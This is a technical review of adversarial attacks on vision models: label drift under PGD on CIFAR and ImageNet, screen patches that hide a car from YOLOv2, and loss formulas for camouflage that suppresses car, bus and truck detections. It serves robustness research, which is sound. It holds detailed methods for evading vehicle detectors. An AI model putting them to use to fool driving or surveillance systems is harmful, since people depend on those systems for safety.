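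The last cell has two values because the paper's figures conflict. Its accuracy table for CIFAR-100 gives the ordinary classifier 0.01% fine accuracy and 24.89% group accuracy under the same attack. Almost every label was wrong, so about 24.9% of the wrong labels were in the right group. The accompanying text also gives a figure of nearly 25%. The mismatch is larger for classifiers trained on PGD examples, where one table gives 39.1% and the other implies 20.9%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures for the ordinary classifier agree to within a percentage point. The paper and its appendices contain no explanation for the mismatch.

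The lower value looks more reliable. Longer runs of 50, 100 and 200 steps gave group accuracies between 24.8% and 25.1%, which support it, although the accuracy table's columns for limits of 4/255 and 8/255 are almost identical, which suggests a copying error. The lower value also fits the rest of the paper's data. When Ma and colleagues limited the total (Euclidean) change to 0.25, the implied share of errors in the right group was 33.9%, and at 0.5 it was 31.7%. A limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a total change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR image, so a further fall is plausible. This evidence is only circumstantial, because the two kinds of limit differ in more than size. Either value is far above the 4% expected by chance.

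When a classifier mislabels an image, the wrong label comes from the true label's group about as often without an attack as under PGD. Attacks therefore seem to exploit mostly confusions the classifier already has. PGD still lowers group-level accuracy, because it causes many more errors overall. It raised the share of all images given a label from the wrong group from 1.1% to 20.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 17.4% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacked image is no more effective at damaging group-level accuracy than a clean one, but this doesn't follow from their comparison, which covers only misclassified images.

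So an ordinary attack causes many group-level errors, but fewer than an attack aimed outside the group can. When Ma and colleagues aimed their attack at labels outside the group, it moved the ordinary classifier's prediction out of the group on every CIFAR-100 image they tried. PGD kept the prediction inside the group on a quarter of its images, because a wrong label there already satisfied its objective.

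### Images that fool a second classifier

Drift also matters when an attacker builds the change on a substitute model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 images that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. Two of the classifiers were vision transformers, then a newer design. The researchers attacked each image on one classifier and tested the result on the others, which produced 289,244 examples that also fooled a second classifier.

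In 71.1% of them, the wrong label was among the top five for the clean image. The true label occupies first place, so four wrong labels out of 999 account for nearly three quarters of the errors, and the second and third places alone account for 59.6%. (The text also gives a count of 215,717 examples, which would be 74.6%, but the tables consistently use 71.1%.)

Each attack in this study aimed at a particular wrong label, so the attacks weren't strictly untargeted. Ozbulak and colleagues then looked at examples that the second classifier gave a different wrong label. The figures therefore describe which label an image gets when the intended one doesn't carry over. The perturbation limit for PGD was also large, at 38/255, nearly five times the one Ma and colleagues used.

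Ozbulak and colleagues then sorted the errors by WordNet category. The table shows some of these categories, along with the share that a random wrong label would produce.

| Category of the original image | Labels in category | Random wrong label | Stayed in category | Landed in the clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Birds | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
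| Vehicles | 66 | 6.5% | 56.2% | 75.0% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 2.1% | 47.2% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 0.3% | 15.4% | 62.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 63.8% |

Dogs account for much of the headline result. They make up 13% of the labels and 18% of the fooling examples, and a wrong label for a dog is nearly always another dog. Motor vehicles are more relevant here. A wrong label for a motor vehicle was about 22 times as likely to be another motor vehicle as chance would predict, yet slightly more than half of the examples received a label outside the category, even though the attack's objective didn't push them out of it.

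The last row shows that attacks on mechanisms landed in the clean top five almost as often as attacks on other groups, but hardly ever on another mechanism. The classifier's ranking predicts which label an attack ends up on. Whether that label is related in meaning depends on how well the ranking matches the chosen groups. It matches closely for dogs and hardly at all for mechanisms.

### When the nearest label is unrelated

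Mopuri and colleagues give individual cases of the same mismatch. They measured how similar two labels are to a classifier by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. For 95% of ImageNet label pairs, the cosine was below 0.1. Brain coral and jackfruit scored 0.23, presumably because both have a bumpy, folded surface, and DeepFool changed the classifier's prediction from one to the other. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is 0.46, far below the 0.7 that counts as related in that study. Backgrounds can have a similar effect. The classifier confused yurts and alps, which often appear under open sky in similar landscapes.

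The drift toward related labels is also weaker with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker adds to every image. One pattern can't push every image toward its nearest boundary, because those boundaries lie in different directions. Mopuri and colleagues found that such patterns send images to a small set of dominant labels. With one pattern on one classifier, all 50,000 validation images ended up in 17% of the labels. Universal patterns also moved images to labels further in meaning from the original than most attacks made for individual images did.

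*Almost for Free* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Its attack on a ResNet classifier applies a small image filter tuned on 1,000 images. At the weaker of two settings, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced the same label out of 1,000, "window screen". At the stronger setting, the most common labels were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%). The attack was untargeted, and the images were too varied for similarity between labels to explain why so many were classified as window screens. The filter may well leave a mesh-like texture that the classifier associates with that label.

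This matters for patches because a printed patch has to work across many views of a car. But it also matters that the patch only has to work on cars.

### Driving data

In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) worked with a model that labels every point in a scan from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They learned one set of changes that applies to any car but to no other class. It moves the car's points by up to 30 cm along the sensor's line of sight and alters their recorded brightness. The untargeted version rewarded any wrong label.

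According to the paper, the attack often makes the model confuse cars with "other-vehicle" and "motorcycle". The paper doesn't include a count of the wrong labels, so the evidence is indirect and comes from the intersection over union (IoU) for each label. IoU is the number of points that both the model and the correct answer give that label, divided by the number that either gives it. If the model starts calling car points "motorcycle", the motorcycle IoU falls even if its labels for the actual motorcycles stay the same.

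| Label | IoU before | IoU after the untargeted attack on cars | IoU after an attack aimed at this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 96.0 | 62.6 | – |
| truck | 89.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 |
| other-vehicle | 54.4 | 16.8 | 16.4 |
| motorcycle | 69.1 | 46.5 | 27.5 |
| bicycle | 47.2 | 36.8 | 33.1 |
| person | 73.8 | 69.0 | – |

As the final column shows, targeting "other-vehicle" lowered its IoU by less than half a point more than the untargeted attack did. The untargeted attack apparently tended toward that label already, and Lehner and colleagues infer that the boundary between car and other-vehicle is weak. For motorcycle, targeting made a difference of 19 points, so the untargeted attack can't have been producing mainly that label.

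Truck belongs on the list too, because its IoU fell by nearly 40 percentage points, more than that of either label already on it. These drops can't be converted directly into numbers of scan points, because the same number of stray points lowers IoU more for a label with few points in the scans. Still, IoU fell much more for the vehicle labels than for "person", which lost 5 percentage points. A shared change restricted to cars seems to push them across their nearest boundary, and the labels on the other side are mostly other traffic.

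For camera images, one class-level study of object detection is less useful here than its subject suggests. In *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Teli and Oh (2021) attacked a Faster R-CNN detector with a separate universal perturbation for each of five COCO labels, meant to make the detector stop reporting that label. They used only images in which the detector had found the object before the attack. As they allowed larger changes, "person" was the most resistant, followed by car, traffic light, truck and stop sign.

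That order nearly matches the number of training images for each label, from 64,115 for "person" down to 1,734 for "stop sign", with only truck and traffic light swapped. More training data may be part of the reason some labels are harder to attack. But the study records only whether detections of a label vanish, not what replaces them. It would count a car that the detector now calls a truck the same way as a car it misses, so the ranking is not evidence for or against drift.

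### Newer models

The counts by Ma, Ozbulak, Mopuri and their colleagues date from 2020 and 2021 and cover only classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Many current systems instead respond to an image in free text. These models don't produce one logit per object, so the nearest label can't be computed from such a list, and someone has to decide whether "a delivery van" is a wrong answer for a car.

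*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests targeted attacks that try to make a multimodal model describe one image as if it were another. On all 12 models, the image pairs in successful attacks were more alike before the attack, as measured by CLIP, than those in failed attacks. The differences were small, and because the comparison groups attacks by outcome afterwards, it can't establish that similarity caused the success. The result agrees with Filus and Cruz-Duarte's finding that targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers reach similar labels more often than dissimilar ones. Neither result measures how often an untargeted attack on a vision-language model ends at a related object.

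## The car patch study that suppressed car, bus and truck

Hoory and colleagues found that some of their attack's successes were bus or truck labels, so they changed the attack to prevent them. Their 2020 study is small, and most of it concerns one parked car in an underground car park, filmed with one phone. But it included the related labels in the objective of a physical attack and tightened the definition of success to match, so its results are direct evidence on whether suppressing related labels works.

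### Screens on a parked car

The study began with a different problem, the viewing angle. A patch on the back of a car can't be seen from the side, and a pattern that works from directly behind may fail from 40 degrees to the left. The researchers therefore mounted 28- and 32-inch flat screens on the back and left side of a Hyundai Elantra and changed the patterns by hand as the camera moved. In practice, a sensor would have to track the camera. They envisioned using the screens on a parked car tracked by a drone and on a truck passing a speed camera.

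To make the patterns, they filmed the car with the screens attached, cut the video into 471 frames and marked the corners of each screen in every frame. Each training step then had four parts:

1. apply the random changes in brightness, contrast and noise;
2. warp the patterns into the right perspective and paste them onto the screens;
3. run YOLOv2 on the resulting frames;
4. compute the objective and adjust the patterns' pixels to lower it.

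The gradient passes through the whole chain, so the search can trace the detector's output back to single pixels of a pattern.

The researchers decided how often to switch patterns by splitting the range of views into parts, training separate patterns for each part, and splitting further as long as the success rate rose. They measured that rate on the test frames, so the best rates for each view are probably a little optimistic. For the filmed tests, the camera moved around the car from four metres away. The detector used COCO's 80 labels, and its design was already four years old.

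### The objective, term by term

The ordinary attack lowers this objective for a patch $p$, where $x_p$ is the image with the patch in it and $f_\theta$ is the detector:

$$J(p, x_p) = \alpha \cdot TV(p) + \text{Loss}(f_\theta(x_p))$$

$TV$ stands for total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ in colour. If $d$ is a pixel's difference from the pixel below it and $r$ its difference from the pixel to its right, $TV$ is the sum of $\sqrt{d^2 + r^2}$ over all pixels in the patch.

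A plain grey patch scores zero on this term, and a fine checkerboard scores high. A camera some metres away would blur the checkerboard, so the term favours patterns with larger areas of similar colour. The constant $\alpha$ sets the term's weight, and the researchers chose it by trial.

The other term measures how strongly the detector responds to the car. Hoory and colleagues tried three versions, all from an earlier patch attack that hid people:

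- the objectness loss is the highest objectness of any box in the image;
- the class loss is the highest probability that any box gives to "car";
- the combined loss is the product of the two.

The semantic patch replaces the single loss with a sum over the related set $C$, here car, bus and truck:

$$J(p, x_p, C) = \alpha \cdot TV(p) + \sum_{y_i \in C} \text{Loss}(f_\theta(x_p), y_i)$$

The earlier five-label example shows what the sum changes. Suppose the detector has a single box with an objectness of 0.9, and its label probabilities are, in turn, those of the clean image, the attack that ended in "truck" and the attack that ended in "cake".

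| Loss | Clean image | Ends in truck | Ends in cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class, car only | 0.661 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Class, summed over $C$ | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.157 |
| Combined, car only | 0.595 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Combined, summed over $C$ | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.141 |
| Objectness | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Objectness, summed over $C$ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

If the loss includes only "car", changing the detector's label from car to truck looks as good as changing it to cake. Summing the scores for car, bus and truck gives a loss that barely changes when probability moves from car to truck. The label probabilities within one box add up to one, so this sum falls only if a label other than these three gains probability. In a full image, each of the three terms takes its own maximum, so the terms can come from different boxes. A plain sum weights the three labels equally, but the scores can be combined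 in other ways.

The objectness loss doesn't depend on any label, so the sum counts the same number three times:

$$\alpha \cdot TV(p) + 3L_{\text{obj}} = 3\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{3} \cdot TV(p) + L_{\text{obj}}\right)$$

This is the ordinary objective with the smoothness term given a third of its usual weight. The overall factor of three hardly matters, because Adam, the optimiser used in the study, rescales its own steps. A "semantic" objectness patch is therefore an ordinary objectness patch that may look slightly rougher.

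### Success rates from behind and from the side

The first tests used the ordinary objective. With the combined loss, one screen kept the detector from reporting a car in 43.4% of frames showing the car's back. Adding a second screen on the left side raised this to 74%. The researchers then varied how many patterns the screens switched between.

| View | Patterns | Objectness loss | Class loss | Combined loss |
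|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back (45°) | 1 | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
| Back (45°) | 2 | 40.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Back (45°) | 3 | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
| Back (45°) | 4 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |
| Left side | 1 | 0% | 9.5% | 90.0% |
| Left side | 2 | 0% | 5.0% | 12.0% |

The study's abstract gives a success rate of up to 90%, which comes from the side view with one pattern and the combined loss. With two patterns, the rate for the same view was 12%. This drop is hard to explain, because two patterns improved results with the class loss in the rear view. Each half of the side view has fewer training frames, which may be part of the reason, but a 78-point difference is also grounds for caution about any single figure in the study.

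For the widest test, the researchers combined the best patterns for the back and the side and filmed across a 90-degree arc. They ran this test with ordinary patches and again with semantic ones. For the semantic patches, they also changed the definition of success, counting only frames in which the detector reported no car, bus or truck.

| Loss | Ordinary patches, no car | Semantic patches, no car, bus or truck |
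|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 40% | 44.28% |
| Class | 41.3% | 35.17% |
| Combined | 80% | 72% |

Hoory and colleagues conclude that the semantic patches were effective, because most of the labels the detector did give were cake, boat, person and traffic light. They don't report how many frames got each label or how many had no detection.

A separate analysis suggests how the combined loss works. The researchers pasted patches into an image of the car and mapped the objectness across YOLOv2's grid. Objectness patches lowered it everywhere, and the detector reported nothing. Class patches left it intact, and the detector drew a box around the car and labelled it "person". To the researchers' surprise, the combined patches didn't lower objectness much either. The combined loss multiplies objectness by the label probability, so lowering either one reduces it, and the label probability was apparently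 easier to lower. If that was also true in the filmed tests, the most successful patches mainly changed the label, and they are the patches most likely to have changed it from car to truck.

### What the added labels contributed

The obvious comparison is 80% with 72%. It suggests that suppressing two extra labels costs only eight points. But the patches and the definition of success both changed between the two figures, and the study never scored the ordinary patches on the stricter definition. A frame without any of the three vehicles is also a frame without a car, so the missing figures have limits:

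| Loss | Ordinary patches, strict measure | Semantic patches, "no car" measure |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | at most 40% | at least 44.28% |
| Class | at most 41.3% | at least 35.17% |
| Combined | at most 80% | at least 72% |

Whether the extra terms helped depends on how often the ordinary patches turned the car into a bus or truck. With the combined loss, the ordinary patches did better even on the strict measure if fewer than one in ten of their successful frames (eight points out of 80) contained a bus or truck. With the class loss, the threshold is about one in seven. The researchers report only that the detector found a bus or truck in "some" frames. They already had the footage and the detector's output, so they could have settled the question by counting those frames.

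The objectness row gives a clue to how much the results vary by chance. In that case, the semantic objective adds nothing about buses or trucks, and the stricter measure can only lower the score on the same footage, yet the rate rose from 40% to 44.28%. The cause could be less weight on smoothness, a different random starting pattern, or small differences in filming. A change of four points is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the added labels.

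The ordinary results show a stronger sign of variation. The quarter circle consists of the back view and the side view, so its success rate should lie between theirs. With the class loss, the best rates were 81% from the back and 9.5% from the side, which fits the overall rate of 41.3% if 44% of the frames show the back. With the combined loss, 74% from the back and 90% from the side fit the overall 80% if about 63% of the frames show the back. With the objectness loss, the best rates were 40% from the back and 0% from the side, so those shares of back-view frames should give an overall rate between 18% and 25%, but the study reports 40%. This discrepancy is at least 15 points, while the gaps between ordinary and semantic patches are only four to eight.

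Hoory and colleagues write that the 90-degree attack contains patches trained with different losses, which is odd because the table has one column per loss. A side pattern trained with another loss might explain the 40% in the objectness column, but then the column wouldn't measure the objectness loss.

The strict measure has two gaps. First, it counts missed cars together with cars labelled "cake", so a patch that only hides cars would also score well, which is probably how the objectness patches did it. Showing that the objective steers labels away from the group requires reporting the two outcomes separately. Second, the measure treats "boat" as unrelated, although COCO puts boat in its vehicle group. Under COCO's grouping, every boat frame would be a failure, and the 72% would fall by an unknown amount.

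The figures don't include a control with blank screens either, but the results for the objectness patches partly make up for this. From the side, those patches never kept YOLOv2 from reporting a car, so the detector's own misses can't have been common in that view. The high rates with other losses must therefore come largely from the patterns.

The study shows that a patch trained on the summed objective can keep a real detector from reporting any of the three labels for a real car in most frames. It doesn't show that using the sum was the reason. Because the result is a rate per frame, it's also unclear how long a system that tracks objects over time would lose the car.

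### Sunlight, other cars and other detectors

Conditions in the underground car park favoured screens. When the researchers repeated the quarter-circle test outdoors at noon on a sunny day, using ordinary patches, the attack largely failed.

| Test of ordinary patches over 90° | Objectness loss | Class loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, underground | 40% | 41.3% | 80% |
| YOLOv2, in sunlight | 15% | 21.6% | 23.2% |
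| YOLOv3, underground patches | 10.5% | 13.8% | 11.7% |

Sunlight reflected off the screens and washed out the patterns. Hoory and colleagues suggest replacing the screens with LED lights on the bodywork, which could also cover more of the car than a rectangular screen.

The failure on YOLOv3 is more informative, because that detector has a similar design to YOLOv2 and was trained on the same dataset. The study says the patches still worked very well on YOLOv3 from behind but failed from the side, which is difficult to reconcile with the overall rates. Even if every success came from rear views, and those made up only 44% of the frames, the class patches would have succeeded in about 31% of the rear-view frames. The attack didn't transfer at all to Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which use a different architecture. An attacker would need to know which detector the target runs, or train the patch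 on several at once, as the researchers propose for future work.

Other cars were less of an obstacle. Patterns made for the Elantra succeeded in 71% of frames on a Fiat Tipo and 51% on a Toyota Corolla. The researchers attributed the difference to the Fiat's similarity to the Elantra in shape and colour, whereas the Toyota was a different colour. That explanation is a guess, because they tested only one car of each model.

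Screen size also affected the success rate. In a digital test, with patterns pasted into the frames, a screen covering 15% of the car's back succeeded more than 90% of the time. Smaller screens did much worse, and larger ones added little. The filmed test with a single screen on the back reached 43.4%. The two tests may not cover the same views, but much of the gap presumably comes from filming a physical screen.

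None of these tests used semantic patches. A semantic patch has to suppress two more labels with the same screens, so there is little reason to expect it to work better than the tested patches in sunlight or against a different detector.

### How later camouflage papers count a truck

Most later work on hiding vehicles covers the whole car body with a pattern called adversarial camouflage. The usual method paints a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural renderer, a network that draws the painted car, passes the gradient from the detector back to the paint. These attacks work far better than a patch on one side when the view changes, but their success measures mostly have the same problem that Hoory and colleagues noticed.

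Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, define the attack success rate as the share of initially detected vehicles that the detector misses or detects falsely after the attack. This excludes vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway, which is an improvement on dividing by all frames. But a car labelled "truck" is a false detection, so it counts as a success. Their loss lowers the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, the objectness, and the probability of "car", but it has no term to lower the probability of "truck".

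They also tested the parts of the loss separately, on four detectors other than the YOLOv3 they had trained against. The class term alone did better on every detector, succeeding on 65% to 83% of vehicles, compared with 43% to 62% for the objectness term alone. This resembles the result from the parked car, where the combined loss worked mostly through the label. However, these success rates don't show how many cars the detectors relabeled as trucks, because a low label probability can also make a detector drop the box.

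Later papers mostly report average precision (AP) for the label "car". AP is calculated for a single label, and mAP is its average over all labels. In these papers, a predicted box must overlap the true one by at least half to count. As with mAP, a car labelled "truck" counts as a missed car and a false truck, but reporting only AP for "car" leaves out the false truck. However, if the detector reports a truck and, less confidently, a car around the same vehicle, AP for "car" still counts the car as found.

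A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Two camouflage patterns are each tested on 100 images, with one car in each image, and the detector makes no other mistakes.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled car | 20 | 30 |
| Labelled truck | 60 | 0 |
| Missed | 20 | 70 |
| AP for "car" | 20% | 30% |
| AP with car, bus and truck merged | 80% | 30% |

Pattern A is the stronger attack when measured by AP for "car". But against a system that treats cars and trucks alike, pattern A hardly works, while pattern B hides the vehicle in most images.

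Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, come closest to dealing with this. They point out that most existing methods lower only the score of the target label, so the detector may keep the box and attach another label. Their "stealth loss" uses every label the detector has:

$$L_{\text{atk}} = -\log\left(1 - \max_{b,\,y}\; o_b \, P_b(y)\right)$$

Here $b$ runs over the boxes that overlap the true car by more than half, $o_b$ is the objectness of a box, and $P_b(y)$ is its score for label $y$. If the car starts with a product $o_b P_b(y)$ of 0.72 and the attack moves all of it to "truck" or "cake", the highest product is still 0.72 and the loss stays at 1.27. The loss falls only when the highest product falls. For instance, it is 0.27 when the highest product is 0.24.

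The stealth loss is a suppression objective whose related set contains every label. Its goal is for the detector to output no box at all, which is possible only because a detector, unlike a classifier, can report nothing. The semantic patch, by contrast, still succeeds if the detector labels the car as a cake.

Suryanto and colleagues also report AP for "car", which doesn't show how well the stealth loss prevents relabelling. In their full system, a YOLOv3 detector had an AP of 24.7% with an older loss that targets a single label and 22.5% with the stealth loss. Averaged over four versions of the system, the figures were 45% and 41%. This improvement of two to four points seems modest, but the real benefit could be larger because the score gives no credit for removing truck labels. In their sample images, a car with an earlier camouflage gets a wrong label and one with theirs goes undetected,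 but they don't report how often either happens.

They also painted a truck and a bus with the pattern, and it outperformed the older camouflages on those too. This suggests that the pattern works on other vehicles, but the experiment doesn't test whether the detector labels a painted car as a truck.

A test on segmentation models, which label every pixel, has the same weakness. For one model trained on Cityscapes, the share of car pixels labelled "car" fell from 90.7% to 17.5%. In the examples shown, the model labelled the car's pixels as road or ignored them. Mistaking a car for road is about as bad an error as a driving system could make here, but the score would be the same if the model had chosen truck.

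Two papers from 2024 return to the narrower goal of suppressing only "car". In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) train their pattern under varied light and fog. Their loss multiplies the objectness, the confidence in "car" and the overlap with the true box, so it falls when the score moves from "car" to "truck". They state that they want the detector to misclassify or miss the vehicle, and in one comparison they treat higher confidence in the wrong label as a sign of a better attack. Suryanto and colleagues, by contrast, want their loss to prevent confident wrong labels.

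Averaged over six detectors, AP for "car" was 75.1% with normal paint, 22.0% with the ACTIVE pattern and 8.2% with the new pattern. The new pattern is clearly better on this usual score. But its loss permits a truck label, which ACTIVE's loss discourages, so part of its lead could come from cars that the detectors now label as trucks. The paper's main results don't merge the vehicle labels, and merging them might change the ranking.

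Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, use an image generator to make more natural-looking camouflage from a text prompt. They too aim to make the detector miss or misclassify the car, and they report AP for "car". Over six detectors, it fell from 77.9% to 49.5%, compared with 50.4% for the ACTIVE pattern. If the detectors relabelled even one car in a hundred as a truck under one pattern and missed it under the other, that would be enough to make this 0.9-point difference hard to interpret.

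ACTIVE scored 22.0% in one test and 50.4% in the other, although the same research group ran both and five of the six detectors are of the same type. The test images evidently matter a great deal, so AP figures from separate papers can't replace a direct comparison.

Newer work uses photographs instead of simulated cars. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, use an image generator to repaint the photographed vehicles so that they match their surroundings. They report that AP fell by more than 38% at the same overlap threshold. A fall in AP is evidence of group-level success only if the scoring treats the vehicle labels as one.

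Merging the labels would take little work because it needs no new attack or images. Anyone who has kept the detector's output can relabel every car, bus and truck as "vehicle" and compute AP again. But some detectors draw both a car box and a truck box around the same object. After relabeling, these are duplicates, and the lower-confidence box must be removed before scoring or it will count as a false detection.

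## Objectives that push an image out of a whole group of labels

The semantic patch lowers the summed scores of car, bus and truck. An attacker can express the same goal with many other formulas, but some that look equivalent fail almost completely. An attack can be targeted, pulling the image towards a chosen label outside the group, or untargeted, pushing the image away from the whole group and accepting any label outside it.

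### Aiming at a label outside the group

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues got around their sled-dog problem by aiming at the label that the classifier considers least likely for the clean image:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \; p(y \mid x)$$

The rest is an ordinary targeted attack. Each step changes a pixel by one brightness level out of 255, and the attack takes 20 steps when the limit is 16 levels. The rule relies on a well-trained classifier ranking something very different last, such as an airplane for a picture of a dog, rather than on a list of related labels.

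Shamsabadi and colleagues later ran this attack on 3,000 ImageNet images, three for each label, and counted how often the new label was outside the original label's group in their 11-group WordNet scheme. For comparison, they also ran the basic iterative method, an untargeted attack much like PGD, and P-FGSM, which skips the most probable labels and picks its target at random from the rest.

| Attack built on ResNet50 | Any wrong label | Label outside the group | Outside the group on ResNet18 | Outside the group on AlexNet |
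|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 40.5% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| P-FGSM | 100% | 89.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| Least likely label, many steps | 100% | 96.9% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Least likely label, one step | 85.0% | 52.6% | 24.4% | 21.1% |

P-FGSM changed the label every time, but 10.2% of the new labels were still in the original group. This is close to chance, since a wrong label drawn at random from these 11 groups has a 10.3% probability of being in the original label's group. The classifier's least likely label was in that group for about 3% of images, so using the classifier's ranking to choose a target reduces these cases but does not eliminate them. An attacker who has a list of the groups can exclude the related labels before choosing a target.

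The last two columns show how the images did on classifiers the attack hadn't used. A single large step was much less reliable on ResNet50 but carried over to the other two classifiers more often.

Aiming at the least likely label also makes the attack harder than necessary. If the classifier ranks "cake" last for a picture of a car, the attack aims for "cake" even when "person" would count as a success and require a smaller change to the image. The added difficulty hardly matters against an ordinary classifier, which an attack can push to almost any label, but it matters more against one that has undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images).

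Ma and colleagues avoid choosing a single target by trying the labels outside the group one at a time. For each label, their attack starts from a random point within the limit and runs targeted PGD. It stops when the classifier outputs the target label or when no outside labels are left. On CIFAR-100, a label has 95 others outside its group, so an attack with 20 steps per target can take 1,900 steps on one image. Ma and colleagues therefore ran it on 1,000 test images instead of the full set.

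The exhaustive attack reduced the adversarially trained classifier's group accuracy to 24.6%, compared with 37.8% for untargeted PGD with the same number of steps. The sample of 1,000 images is easily large enough to support this 13-point gap. Testing with untargeted PGD alone would therefore have made the classifier look much more robust to attacks that push images out of their group than it was.

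Kumano and colleagues keep the exhaustive search but try the outside labels in descending order of their logits on the clean image. They can also stop after a fixed number of targets. The table shows group accuracy for adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 steps per target.

| Outside labels tried | CIFAR-100 | Time | ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – | 64.2% | – |
| 1 | 28.2% | 1 min | 27.5% | 2 min |
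| 3 | 26.1% | 4 min | 22.5% | 6 min |
| 5 | 25.7% | 7 min | 21.9% | 9 min |
| All, by logit | 25.4% | 138 min | 20.6% | 1,530 min |
| All, in list order | 25.4% | 170 min | 20.6% | 2,030 min |

On CIFAR-100, the first target causes most of the drop in group accuracy. The next four lower group accuracy by 2.5 points, and the remaining 90 lower it by 0.3 points and take more than two hours. In the full search, sorting the targets saves no time on the quarter of images for which every target fails, because the attack has to try all 95 labels on each of them whatever the order.

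Aiming at a single target works less well on ImageNet. An ordinary untargeted attack reduced group accuracy to 26.1%, slightly lower than the 27.5% from aiming at the most probable label outside the group. The ImageNet groups are small, so an untargeted attack often pushes the image out of its group without being designed to, and it can move toward whichever outside label is easiest to reach.

Ma and colleagues built a classifier from one network that predicts the group and further networks that choose the fine label within each group. It multiplies the two predictions to get the probability of a fine label. An attacker can target the group network alone, which leaves only 19 other groups to try on CIFAR-100.

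Ma and colleagues conclude that attacking the group network is weaker than attacking the whole system, but they used 20 steps for the first attack and 200 for the second. When both attacks used 20 steps, attacking the group network reduced the accuracy of the version trained with PGD examples to 30.0%, while attacking the whole system reduced it to 25.8%. The two attacks were nearly equal on a version with a different defence (29.4% and 29.2%), and attacking the group network was more effective on the undefended version (0% against 4.0%).

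Because the system multiplies the group network's probabilities by those of the networks for each group, an attack on the whole system can succeed without fooling the group network. Suppose the group network gives vehicles 0.55 and animals 0.45. If the vehicle network gives car 0.5 and the animal network gives cat 0.9, the products are 0.275 for car and 0.405 for cat. The system outputs "cat" even though the group network still gives vehicles the higher probability.

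### Why adding up cross-entropies fails

Untargeted attacks need only one run per image, which makes the choice of loss more important. Kumano and colleagues compared 15 losses for this purpose. The most obvious one takes the cross-entropy that an ordinary attack raises and adds it up over the related set $C$:

$$L = -\sum_{i \in C} \ln p_i$$

On an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier, 100 steps of PGD with this loss reduced group accuracy only from 87.5% to 77.2%, while an ordinary attack that ignored groups reduced it to 30.1%. Kumano and colleagues explain that each cross-entropy term lowers one label's probability and raises the probabilities of all other labels, including the others in the group, so the terms work against each other.

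A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how bad the conflict can get. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a car these probabilities: car 0.60, truck 0.25, bus 0.10, person 0.04 and cake 0.01. With softmax, the gradient of $-\ln p_i$ with respect to the logit $z_j$ is $p_j - 1$ if $j$ is the label $i$ itself, and $p_j$ otherwise. Adding this up over the three vehicles gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 3p_j - 1 & \text{for car, truck and bus} \\ 3p_j & \text{for person and cake} \end{cases}$$

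For car, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit is 3 × 0.60 − 1, or +0.80. The attack changes the image to raise the loss, so it pushes the car logit up. It also pushes truck (−0.25) and bus (−0.70) down and person (+0.12) slightly up. The strongest push therefore raises the true label, car. In a set of three, the attack pushes up any label with a probability above one third. In the five-label groups of CIFAR-100, the threshold is one fifth.

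More steps don't help because the loss can grow very large if just one or two of the three vehicle probabilities become tiny. The loss is minus the logarithm of the product of all three.

| Classifier's probabilities (car, truck, bus, person, cake) | Output | Summed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 | car | 4.20 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 | person | 6.91 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | car | 9.24 |

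The loss is higher when the classifier is almost certain of the right answer than when the attack has succeeded. An attack can therefore maximize the loss and still leave the image labelled "car".

A variant that Kumano and colleagues tested does even worse, leaving 79.4% group accuracy. It combines the three cross-entropies with a log-sum-exp, $\ln \sum_i e^{a_i}$, a smooth maximum that gives the most weight to the largest term. The largest cross-entropy belongs to the least probable label in the group. In the example, 64% of the weight goes to bus, which was never close to being the output, and the car logit still gets a push of +0.49.

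### Losses that treat the group as a whole

The conflict disappears if the attack adds the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

$$L = -\ln \sum_{i \in C} p_i$$

This loss rises only when probability leaves the group, so strengthening the true label does not raise it. In the example, the three vehicles have a total probability of 0.95, and the gradient is −0.032 for car, −0.013 for truck, −0.005 for bus, +0.040 for person and +0.010 for cake. Every component has the right sign, but all are small, and they shrink further as the group's total approaches 1.

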